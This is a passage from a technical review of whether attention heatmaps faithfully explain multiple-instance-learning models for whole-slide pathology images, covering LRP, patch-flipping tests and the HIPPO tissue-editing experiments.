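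Inside a transformer, the value vectors play a part similar to the scores, which is why the stroma square could outweigh the tumour square in the earlier example of a single head. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a partial remedy, which takes the size of these vectors into account. For a head with output projection $W^O$, the idea is to replace the weight $a_j$ of token $j$ with the length of what the head actually adds,

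$$\lVert a_j\, v_j W^O \rVert$$

where $v_j$ is the token's value vector. This corrects for size but not for direction, so it still can't distinguish evidence for cancer from evidence against it.

Deeper layers add another difficulty because their tokens already combine information from several patches, as in the second layer of Wagner and colleagues' model. If an earlier layer had copied tumour information into the stroma token, that token might have a score of +3, and part of its contribution would come from the tumour. Serrano and Smith point out that their test can't detect this, since it starts from the vectors that enter the last attention layer. In slide models, deleting the patch before the first layer avoids the problem, and researchers have since run such tests on a large scale.

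### Sets where the right answer is known

Neither side in the dispute had a reliable list of the words that mattered. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) solved this in *Is Attention Interpretation?* by building artificial data with known answers. They trained models with Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling to classify sets of 250 items. The items were short lists of random numbers, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. As in multiple instance learning, the models were trained with labels only for whole sets.

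A set's label followed one of three rules. The first made a set positive if it contained at least one item of a particular type. The second required two types together, as when two groups of cancer cells support each other's growth. The third required exactly one of the two types. Haab and colleagues counted the relevant types as important and everything else as unimportant.

For each positive set, Haab and colleagues calculated the chance that a random important item got more attention than a random unimportant one. A score of 1 is perfect, and random attention would score about 0.5. Since researchers with real slides can't choose a model by this score, they picked the five settings with the best classification accuracy for each problem and trained 100 models with each setting, from different random starts. They called attention misleading if the score was below 0.65.

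| Data | Rule for a positive set | Mean score | Misleading: single model | Misleading: average of 20, same settings | Misleading: average of 20, mixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One type present | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Numbers | Both types | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Numbers | Exactly one of two | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | One type present | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
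| Digits | Both types | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | Exactly one of two | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | One type present | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both types | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Exactly one of two | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention was rarely misleading under the simplest rule, the classical version of multiple instance learning. It was misleading more often when the label depended on a combination of types, and in one case most models had misleading attention. Many slide-level predictions, such as survival, may well depend on combinations too.

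Averaging the attention of 20 models helped in most cases. Mixing models with different settings worked best overall and eliminated misleading attention in seven of the nine problems. Haab and colleagues suspect averaging fails when the models disagree too much about which items are important, and they suggest a majority vote instead.

High accuracy did little to ensure a high attention score. In seven of the nine problems, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its attention score was 0.12 or less. In the simplest problem with numbers, every model with the selected settings classified all validation sets correctly, but the best and worst attention scores for one of these settings differed by 0.74.

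The three-patch example suggests how a model can predict correctly with uninformative attention. A model could give every cell the same weight but score each cancer cell 1 and every other cell 0. The average score would be above zero whenever there is a cancer cell, so the prediction would always be correct, yet the attention map would be flat. Many of the misleading models spread their attention almost evenly over most of the data. Their weights didn't pick out the important items, but the models may still have used them.

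The percentages may not apply to real slides. In these sets, about half or more of the items were of an important type, whereas a lymph node may contain very little tumour. When important items are common, even an average that weights all items almost equally works, so selective attention was less necessary for accurate predictions. Haab and colleagues report that changing the proportions made little difference except in extreme cases, but a tiny tumour on a slide of thousands of patches is an extreme case.

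### Attention that changes between epochs

The random start is not the only source of variation. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, looked at how attention changes within a single training run. They compared the weights on a slide after one epoch, or pass through the training data, with those after the next:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_t, \alpha_{t+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \alpha_{t,k} \log\frac{\alpha_{t,k}}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \alpha_{t+1,k} \log\frac{\alpha_{t+1,k}}{m_k}$$

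Here $\alpha_{t,k}$ is the weight of patch $k$ after epoch $t$, and $m_k$ is the average of the patch's two weights. The result is 0 if the weights are identical and about 0.69 if no patch has weight in both maps. It should approach 0 as the model's attention to the tissue stabilizes.

Ye and colleagues report that attention weights kept shifting from epoch to epoch in four common slide models on two public datasets. They show this on individual slides for attention pooling, TransMIL and DSMIL, which compares every patch with the highest-scoring one. If the shifts are typical, the tissue that a published map highlights may depend partly on when the researchers stopped training.

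This differs slightly from the case Jain and Wallace described, because the rest of the model also changes between epochs, and its predictions may change too. A map from a single epoch may still be accurate about the model at that epoch, but the change makes it a poor basis for claims about the disease. Comparing maps from several late epochs would be an easy check, especially if limited to slides where the prediction stayed the same.

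To address this, they train the attention weights to stay close to those of a second, slowly changing copy of the attention module, much like the teacher in DINO. The copy also replaces softmax with a function that spreads the weights more evenly. Adding both changes to ordinary attention pooling raised its F1 score from 0.680 to 0.753 on a set of breast-tissue slides. F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

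Ye and colleagues also compared attention maps with pathologists' outlines of the tumour in CAMELYON16, using the Dice score, where 1 means perfect overlap. Their full model scored 0.586, CLAM 0.459 and TransMIL only 0.103, although TransMIL had reached an AUC of 0.943 on the same dataset with one of the encoders. However, they rescaled the weights between 0 and 1 and counted only patches above 0.5 as tumour. A model with one very heavily weighted patch will therefore score badly even if all its attention is on the tumour.

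Ye and colleagues describe their model's maps as more faithful, but neither stability nor overlap with the outlines can establish that. They would have to show that the patches their maps highlight affect the model's output more than the patches that other maps highlight.

### How pathology papers worded their claims in 2026

Seven years after the dispute began, claims about what attention maps show still varied between pathology papers, and sometimes within a single paper. In *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection*, Guan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained CLAM to detect tertiary lymphoid structures, which are organised clusters of immune cells that can form in tumours. In pancreatic cancer, a pathologist found that areas with high attention often overlapped with these structures. In head and neck cancer, the model also attended to ordinary lymph nodes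 and other groups of immune cells.

Guan and colleagues are careful to state that they did not measure the overlap between the attention maps and lymphoid structures, and they present the maps only as "illustrative examples". But in the same section, they write that attention maps highlight the regions that "contribute most to the model prediction". Measuring the overlap wouldn't test this claim about contribution.

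In *A foundation model-based multi-instance learning framework for accurate prediction*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) also used CLAM, here to predict from slides of prostate tumours whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The AUC was 0.850 on patients from an outside collection. In patients whose cancer had spread, the high-attention areas were mostly at the border between tumour and stroma, and in the others they were mostly well-formed glands. Zeng and colleagues go further, describing these areas as the model's focus and saying that pathologists confirmed their "biological plausibility".

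Zeng and colleagues had two pathologists rate patches with high and low attention from 60 slides without knowing which were which. This is a good design and an improvement on Wagner and colleagues, whose pathologists saw only patches with high attention. However, Zeng and colleagues don't report the ratings for the two groups, so readers can't tell how much they differed.

They list as a limitation that they did not validate the function of the highlighted regions, so it remains open whether these features cause the cancer to spread. Without new patients, they could still have investigated the separate question of whether the highlighted tissue drives the model's prediction. Because CLAM's classifier is linear, they could have multiplied each patch's attention weight by its classifier score and mapped the contributions. They could then have deleted the patches with high attention and run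 the model again.

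## xMIL: slide heatmaps tested by removing patches

The work of Hense and colleagues centers on a test that Zeng and colleagues left out, which is to delete patches in the order of a heatmap and run the model again. Their 2024 paper introduced xMIL, short for explainable multiple instance learning, and compared attention with four other ways of scoring patches on four pathology tasks. A larger comparison from the same group, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, March 2026), tested six kinds of heatmap on ten datasets. Attention did poorly in both studies, but the best method differed between them.

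### What a slide heatmap should show

Hense and colleagues drop the classical assumption that one positive patch makes the slide positive. They give each patch an evidence score, which measures its impact on the slide's label, and they require these scores to meet three conditions.

A patch's score must be able to depend on the other patches. For example, a benign growth called a high-grade adenoma can look just like cancer in a single patch, so a pathologist needs the surrounding tissue to tell them apart.

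The scores also have to separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, because one slide can contain both. In survival prediction, for example, the same slide can show a strong immune response, which suggests longer survival, and an aggressive growth pattern, which suggests shorter survival. A patch gets a positive score if it supports the label, a negative score if it counts against the label, and zero if it is irrelevant.

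Finally, the scores have to rank the patches by impact. The more strongly a patch supports the label, the higher its score must be, and the more strongly it counts against the label, the lower its score must be.

Single-patch scoring, which Wagner and colleagues used for their class-score maps, doesn't meet the first requirement because it runs the model on each patch alone. Attention can't meet the second because its weights are never negative.

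The definition refers to the slide's true label, but these methods all explain a trained model's output. If the model has learned to rely on the wrong tissue, a perfect explanation will highlight that tissue.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Hense and colleagues' own proposal is to adapt layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an existing method, to slide models. LRP starts with the model's output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

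$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j^{(l+1)}$$

Here $r_j^{(l+1)}$ is the relevance of number $j$ in the later layer, and $q_{ij}$ is what number $i$ in the earlier layer contributed to it. In a linear layer, $q_{ij}$ is the value of number $i$ multiplied by the weight that connects it to number $j$. The fractions for each $j$ sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by numbers close to zero, which makes this slightly inexact.)

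An attention layer needs its own rule. Its output for token $j$ is $y_j = \sum_k p_{kj} z_k$, where $p_{kj}$ is the attention weight and $z_k$ is the vector that token $k$ passes on. The rule treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and divides the relevance of each feature $d$ separately:

$$R(z_{kd}) = \sum_j \frac{z_{kd}\, p_{kj}}{\sum_i z_{id}\, p_{ij}}\; R(y_{jd})$$

To get one score per patch, we add up the relevance of all its features.

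We can do this by hand for a slide with two patches. Patch A has the feature vector $(4, 2)$ and an attention weight of 0.25, and patch B has $(0, 2)$ and 0.75. Attention pooling gives the slide vector $(1, 2)$. A linear classifier with weights $(3, -1)$ gives a score of $3 - 2 = 1$.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the slide vector | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Relevance of patch A | +3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
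| Relevance of patch B | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

All of feature 1 came from patch A, so A gets the whole +3. A supplied 0.5 of feature 2's value of 2 in the slide vector and B supplied 1.5, so A gets −0.5 of the −2 and B gets −1.5. An attention map would show B with three times the weight of A, although B counts against the class.

In a model this simple, LRP always gives the patch's attention weight multiplied by its classifier score, which is the contribution from the three-patch example. That product can be calculated without LRP. LRP becomes useful when several layers mix the patches, because it can trace the relevance back through those layers to the original patches.

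LRP's attention rule treats the attention weights as fixed, so it accounts for the information that patches pass to one another but not for their influence on the weights. If patch B affects the prediction only by making the class token attend more to patch A, the rule assigns relevance to A and none to B.

### Digits with known evidence

Hense and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial bags of 30 handwritten digits, where they could define the right answer for each digit. In the first task, the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the second task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 are positive and 5, 7 and 9 are negative, and the bag is positive if it contains more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones. In the third task, the bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 is evidence only if the bag also contains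 a 2 or a 4.

They measured how well each method ranked the supporting digits highest and the opposing digits lowest. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the average score over 30 trained models, first for attention pooling and then for TransMIL.

| Task | Random scores | Attention | Single-patch scoring | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, both or neither | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
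| Positive against negative digits | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| Consecutive digits | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Attention was barely better than random when the model had to weigh positive digits against negative ones. This makes sense, because a map without signs can't show which digits are positive and which are negative.

Single-patch scoring did nearly as well as LRP on that task because each digit there means the same in every bag. Its scores were lower for consecutive digits, where context matters, but LRP led by only 0.04 with either model, no more than the typical variation between training runs.

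Additive MIL needs no separate explanation method because it calculates each patch's contribution as a score and adds up the scores. This design made the model less accurate in all three tasks. In the consecutive digits task, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for attention pooling and 0.92 for TransMIL.

### Patch flipping on four sets of slides

On real slides, nobody knows the right evidence score for each patch. Hense and colleagues therefore used patch flipping, which measures how well a heatmap predicts the effect of removing patches. They sorted the patches by their heatmap scores and divided them into 100 equal groups. They removed the highest-scoring group and ran the model on the rest, then removed the next group, and so on until no patches were left. They plotted the model's probability for the correct class at each step and calculated the area under the curve:

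$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m)$$

where $X_m$ is the slide without its first $m$ groups and $f$ is the model's output. If the heatmap has found the patches that support the prediction, the curve falls quickly and the area is small.

The four tasks were to find tumour in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16), tell two subtypes of lung cancer apart, detect human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck tumours, and detect TP53 mutations in lung tumours. HPV infection affects the patient's outlook and the choice of treatment. Only 43 of the 433 head and neck slides were positive. The models ranged from very accurate on the first two tasks (AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96) to mediocre on TP53 (0.71 and 0.75).

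| Task | Aggregator | Random order | Attention | Single-patch scoring | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tumour | Attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Lymph-node tumour | TransMIL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung subtype | Attention pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Lung subtype | TransMIL | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV | Attention pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
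| HPV | TransMIL | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 | Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TP53 | TransMIL | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

LRP had the smallest area in every row. For HPV, removing patches in order of attention, highest first, lowered the model's output only slightly more than removing them at random.

For TP53 with TransMIL, attention did much better than a random order and also beat single-patch scoring. Hense and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh in concluding that attention was not faithful outside the simple task of finding tumour in lymph nodes.

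Scores also vary widely between slides. For attention pooling on lymph nodes, attention scores 0.65 on average with a standard deviation of 0.46, which is nearly the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average. On most slides, the output must therefore have either collapsed almost at once or barely changed. This is likely because 60% of the slides in this collection have no tumour, and a healthy slide usually remains healthy when patches are removed.

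### A slide wrongly called HPV-negative

One head and neck slide shows why the sign of the evidence matters. The tumour was HPV-positive, but TransMIL gave it an HPV score close to 0. On the LRP map, the tumour border was red, which means evidence for infection, and a large area inside the tumour was blue, which means evidence against it. The model had found signs of HPV, but the evidence against infection was stronger. (The text of the paper once calls this slide a false positive, but the figure caption and the score show that it was a false negative.)

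A pathologist found an unusually high density of lymphocytes at the border, a common sign of HPV infection in these tumours. The attention map did not explain the negative prediction or distinguish the two areas.

Single-patch scoring failed on this slide. Every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, although the model gave the whole slide a score near 0. Hense and colleagues saw the same pattern on other slides. They suggest that a single patch without context may not be informative for this task.

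Their reading of the LRP map is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. They ran patch flipping only on correctly classified slides, so this slide was not tested. They could have checked their explanation by deleting the blue area inside the tumour and seeing whether the model then predicted HPV.

### The larger comparison of 2026

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues kept the four classification tasks and added two regression and four survival tasks. The regression tasks were to predict the activity of the gene AURKA in breast tumours and the homologous recombination deficiency (HRD) score, which measures a defect in DNA repair. The survival tasks covered breast, kidney, brain and bowel cancer.

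They combined each task with two frozen patch encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2) and three aggregators, for a total of 60 settings. The aggregators were attention pooling, a transformer, and MambaMIL, which processes the patches as a sequence before applying attention pooling.

Three of the six methods were attention, single-patch scoring and LRP, and the other three use gradients. The simplest gradient method squares the gradient of the output for each patch, and another multiplies the gradient by the patch's features. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the features, but it uses the average gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real slide.

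They also improved patch flipping by running it in both directions. Removing the highest-scoring patches first should lower the output quickly, and removing the lowest-scoring patches first should keep it high for a long time. Their measure is the difference between the two areas:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUPC}_{\text{lowest first}} - \text{AUPC}_{\text{highest first}}$$

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. Suppose we measure the output after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of a slide's patches. Removing the highest-scoring patches first gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with an average of 0.26. Removing the lowest-scoring first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, with an average of 0.73. The SRG is the difference, 0.47. A random heatmap should score about 0.

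The xMIL paper ranked the six methods and a random heatmap on each slide from 1 (best) to 7. Over all settings, the average rank was 1.8 for single-patch scoring, 2.1 for LRP and 2.8 for integrated gradients. The other three methods, including attention, averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Pairwise comparisons gave the same two groups, with attention and the random heatmap both in the worse one.

Attention had its best results in classification, especially in finding tumour in lymph nodes. There, it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in one setting with attention pooling and one with MambaMIL. But integrated gradients did worse than LRP and single-patch scoring in classification.

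The best method depended mainly on the aggregator and the type of task. LRP was best for transformers, and single-patch scoring was best for attention pooling and MambaMIL. For example, in an attention-pooling model that predicted HRD, single-patch scoring ranked 1.5 on average and LRP 2.1, although the difference in SRG was negligible. In a transformer that predicted kidney cancer survival, LRP ranked 1.4 on average and single-patch scoring 2.3.

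Single-patch scoring did so well there partly because of how attention pooling computes the slide's score. With a linear classifier, that score is a weighted average of the patches' classifier scores. A patch on its own has a weight of 1, so single-patch scoring returns its classifier score. Removing the patch with the highest score can never raise a weighted average, so the curve can't rise before the slide is empty.

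LRP has no such guarantee. It ranks patches by contribution, and removing a patch with a small positive contribution can raise the average, as it did with the stroma in the three-patch example. Patch flipping can therefore favour single-patch scoring over LRP. But the guarantee doesn't cover how fast the curve falls, so LRP can still score better. In the 2024 study, it did so on all four tasks with attention pooling.

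With TransMIL in 2024, integrated gradients was no better than a random order on three of the four tasks, but in 2026 it was consistently in the better group. The later study used different encoders, a more general transformer design and the two-way measure, and any of these could explain the change. Researchers should therefore test any of these methods on their own model before using it, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend.

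Klaus-Robert Müller, a senior author of both studies, helped develop LRP and co-founded the pathology AI company Aignostics. The 2026 study nevertheless ranked single-patch scoring slightly above LRP overall.

### Are slides with missing patches natural?

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that because slide models accept any number of patches, a deletion test can leave a patch out without giving the model an input unlike any it has seen. Such unfamiliar inputs are a common objection to deletion tests. If someone paints a black square over part of a photograph, for example, the output may change because of the square and not what it covers.

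Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the method of removal can matter. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion, then removed parts of the scans in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from attending to those parts.

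The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random order and three saliency methods, averaged over the three classes. Grad-CAM combines the model's internal features with gradients, HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient rollout adds gradients to attention rollout.

| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
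| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black squares, the three methods performed practically the same as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. All three were clearly better than random with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that black squares make the images so unnatural that the model's confidence falls wherever the squares are placed.

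They also stress that the ranking changed with the removal method. Grad-CAM and gradient rollout swapped places, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The more convincing result is that a poor removal method can hide real differences between heatmaps. Attention masking is also the method most similar to leaving a patch out of a slide, so the study mostly supports patch flipping.

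A slide model that accepts any number of patches may still give unreliable scores for some numbers. In Hense and colleagues' HPV slide, for example, every patch scored above 0.95 on its own, but the whole slide scored near 0. Both studies trained their models on samples of 2,048 patches per slide. Slides in the 2024 study averaged about 10,500 patches, so once 81% are removed, the model has fewer patches than it usually had in training. The mix of tissue also becomes unusual, because training samples were drawn at random from the whole slide, whereas patch flipping may leave no tumour or only tumour.

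The two-way measure solves part of this problem. If the output changes only because few patches are left, it changes equally in both directions, and subtracting one area from the other cancels the change. The measure can't correct for unusual mixtures of tissue, because these differ between the two directions.

The breast MRI study also suggests that comparisons like these are somewhat unfair to attention, because attention maps are the same for every class while Grad-CAM's are specific to one. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention. Some of attention's poor results in pathology may therefore come from its lack of a sign and not from highlighting irrelevant tissue. Ranking patches by the absolute size of their LRP scores would give a fairer comparison. But the lack of a sign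 is still a defect in a map meant to explain why the model chose one diagnosis over another.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares saliency methods on several kinds of image model, reports faithfulness scores near zero for single images and attributes them to noise in standard occlusion tests. It recommends filling the removed parts with realistic content, or using causal and localization tests.

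### Comparing maps with expert regions and genes

Researchers can also compare a heatmap with regions that experts have marked, as Ye and colleagues did with tumour outlines. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, so the results can differ from those of patch flipping.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) tests the same whole-slide heatmaps on how well they find the right patches and on a deletion test. WaFR had an average patch-level AUC of 0.949, against 0.625 for occlusion, which hides parts of the slide and records the change in the output. In the deletion test, WaFR's average lead over occlusion was only 0.033. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a large gain in finding the right patches doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in the deletion test.

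Expert knowledge is useful for judging whether the model relies on the right tissue. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide and counted the types of cells in them. The slides fell into four groups, with one outlier. In one group, the patches contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, they contained many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide in the group came from the tonsil.

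HPV-positive tumours often start in the tonsils, so the model may have learned to recognise the organ instead of the infection. In that case, the LRP map would be faithful, and deleting the highlighted patches would lower the HPV score. The map would pass the patch-flipping test, and a pathologist would have to notice that the model may be using a shortcut.

A third group of slides consisted mostly of tumour cells. In five of these HPV-positive slides, the pathologist found none of the typical signs of infection, although the model had classified many slides in the group correctly. The model may have found a sign that pathologists don't know about, or it may be using another shortcut, and the map alone can't show which.

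Gene measurements can be used to check heatmaps without relying on what a pathologist recognises. Srikanthan and colleagues compared attention with gene activity in general, but Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained transformers to predict one gene's total activity in a piece of tissue. They then compared each patch's heatmap score with the gene's measured activity in that patch. The model had not been given these patch-level measurements.

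LRP, integrated gradients and single-patch scoring had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements for the gene FASN on three of four breast-cancer slides. For ERBB2, their correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on the third and about 0.15 on the fourth. Attention had consistently lower correlations for both genes. These results are encouraging for the other three methods, but there were only four slides, and the researchers chose two genes that their models could predict well.

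### Evidence from combinations of tissue

All of these heatmaps give each patch one number, so they can't show how the model combines evidence from different patches. For example, they can't show whether a model predicts HPV only when tumour and lymphocytes are both present, or when either is present.

| Tissue left on the slide | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lymphocytes | HPV | HPV |
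| Tumour only | No HPV | HPV |
| Lymphocytes only | No HPV | HPV |
| Neither | No HPV | No HPV |

The first model needs both tumour and lymphocytes, while the second needs only one of them. Both models treat the two tissues alike, so a heatmap could give tumour and lymphocytes equal scores in both cases. Tests of one tissue at a time can also mislead. Removing only the tumour changes the first model's prediction but not the second's, even though the second model also uses tumour. Testing with only one tissue present gives the opposite impression, that the second model uses that tissue and the first does not.

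*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches logical rules built from AND, OR and NOT, such as "tumour AND lymphocytes" or "tumour AND NOT dead tissue". On artificial data, the method reliably recovered the rules the researchers had built in. In tumour detection, the best-matching rules differed between slides and exposed hidden errors.

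Luo and colleagues also applied the method to HPV prediction in head and neck cancer. The rules helped separate patients with better and worse survival beyond what HPV status alone showed, though the researchers describe the clinical relevance only as potential.

Rules like these are practical only for a small number of regions or tissue types. Ten tissue types can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. A slide with 10,000 patches has far too many combinations to test, so someone first has to decide how to group the patches, and a rule can only describe differences that the grouping preserves.

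## HIPPO and counterfactual attention: changing the tissue or the weights

Patch flipping tests a heatmap by removing patches in order of their heatmap scores. To find out whether a model relies on tumour, fat or immune cells, researchers can instead choose patches by the tissue they show, remove them or add them to another slide, and run the model again. They can also keep all the tissue and replace the attention weights, which supports claims about how the model weighted the tissue rather than about the tissue itself.

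### Necessary and sufficient tissue

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIPPO, a toolkit for changing the tissue in a model's input. It deletes patch vectors to remove tissue and copies vectors from another slide to add it. Attention pooling accepts any number of patches in any order, so the model can process the altered list as usual.

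As with the heads of MHAttnSurv, a region is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the prediction alone. In the earlier HPV example, one model requires both tumour and lymphocytes, so each is necessary but not sufficient. The other model requires only one of the two, so either is sufficient and neither is necessary.

| HIPPO experiment | Question |
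|---|---|
| Remove the tumour from a positive slide | Is tumour necessary? |
| Remove everything except the tumour | Is tumour sufficient? |
| Add tumour to a normal slide | Is tumour sufficient? |
| Add a ring of tissue from around a tumour to a normal slide | Is the surrounding tissue sufficient? |
| Remove fat from a slide where the model missed the tumour | Is the fat necessary for the error? |
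| Add that fat to other positive slides | Is the fat sufficient for the error? |
| Remove immune cells from low-risk slides | Are they necessary for a low predicted risk? |
| Add immune cells to high-risk slides | Are they sufficient for a lower predicted risk? |
| Remove the patches with the most attention | Are they necessary for the prediction? |

In the experiments that add tissue, "sufficient" has a looser meaning because the slide also contains other tissue. These experiments show whether the added region is enough to change the prediction on that slide.

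### Tumour in lymph nodes

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained five attention-pooling models on CAMELYON16 for each of six patch encoders. For each encoder, they kept the model that did best on the 129 test slides, so the measured accuracy is probably slightly too high. Of these slides, 22 contain macrometastases (tumours more than 2 millimetres across) and 27 contain only smaller micrometastases. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, so the researchers knew which patches to remove or copy.

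The table gives the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on positive and negative slides) on the original slides. The other columns give the share of altered slides that the model classified correctly.

| Encoder | Original slides | Tumour removed | Only tumour left | Tumour added to normal slides | One tumour patch added to normal slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
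| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | 0.77 (macrometastases only) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CTransPath | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The UNI model classified every original slide correctly. After the researchers removed every patch that touched the outlined tumour, it still classified 27% of the positive slides as positive, and 41% of those with macrometastases. The outlined tumour was not necessary for these positive predictions.

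A tumour can change the tissue around it, so Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also removed a margin around each tumour. Removing 256 micrometres raised the share of slides that the UNI model correctly called negative from 0.73 to 0.86, and removing 1,024 micrometres raised it to 0.88. The other models' results hardly changed. Much of the UNI model's remaining evidence for tumour therefore seems to lie within a quarter of a millimetre of the removed tumour. It could be a reaction of the healthy tissue, or tumour cells just outside the outline.

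They then tested whether the surrounding tissue was enough to produce a positive result. They cut a ring 1,024 micrometres wide from around each tumour, added it to all 80 normal slides, and averaged the predictions. The rings from 10 of the 49 positive slides produced a positive result with UNI, and those from 5 with Phikon. When the ring started 256 micrometres outside the tumour, the numbers were 7 with UNI and 5 with Phikon. On a real slide, such tissue would normally come with a tumour, so a model that relies on it may do little harm, unless another disease changes the tissue in a similar way.

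The UNI model classified one slide with a micrometastasis correctly when given the whole slide, but incorrectly when only the tumour was left. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the surrounding tissue alone was driving the prediction. However, the experiment shows only that the tumour was not sufficient for a correct prediction. The model may have needed both the tumour and the surrounding tissue, and testing it on the same slide without the tumour would help to settle this.

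With the other five encoders, removing the healthy tissue helped the model find micrometastases, and with RetCCL it found twice as many. The healthy tissue had therefore contributed to some of the misses.

### How much tumour is enough?

Micrometastases were harder to detect than macrometastases when the researchers added them to normal slides. The share detected was 0.96 with UNI, 0.91 with Phikon, 0.85 with Virchow2, 0.75 with REMEDIS and 0.40 with RetCCL. (The paper prints 0.93 for CTransPath, which would mean that it did worse on large tumours than on small ones. A value of 0.83 would fit its other results.)

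In a more extreme test, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, to each normal slide. UNI missed it on 33 of 80 slides, CTransPath on 28 and Virchow2 on 24, while the other three models never missed it. This shows that a model with perfect test accuracy can miss a very small tumour. But every slide received the same patch, so the result doesn't reliably show which encoder is best for small tumours. When they added increasing numbers of random tumour patches, UNI did best and RetCCL did worst. Most models stopped improving at about 16 patches, or 0.26 square millimetres.

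The amount matters because the patches compete for attention. Suppose a slide has 10,000 normal patches, each with a raw attention score of 0 and a classifier score of −1. We add $n$ tumour patches with a raw attention score of $r$ and a classifier score of +5. The slide's total is then

$$S = \frac{5n\,e^r - 10{,}000}{n\,e^r + 10{,}000}$$

The model predicts tumour if $S$ is above zero, which requires $n\,e^r > 2{,}000$. A single tumour patch needs a raw score above 7.6, but 16 patches need only 4.8 each. If each tumour patch has a raw score of 6, the model predicts tumour only when there are at least five of them.

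Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also searched for the largest tumour that a model would miss. They started with a slide with its tumour removed and repeatedly added the tumour patch that gave the lowest model output. In some cases, they could add 1.5 square millimetres, or about 90 patches, before the model predicted tumour. This is a worst case, because the search picks the least convincing patches and a real tumour would usually include more typical ones.

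### Fat and blue ink

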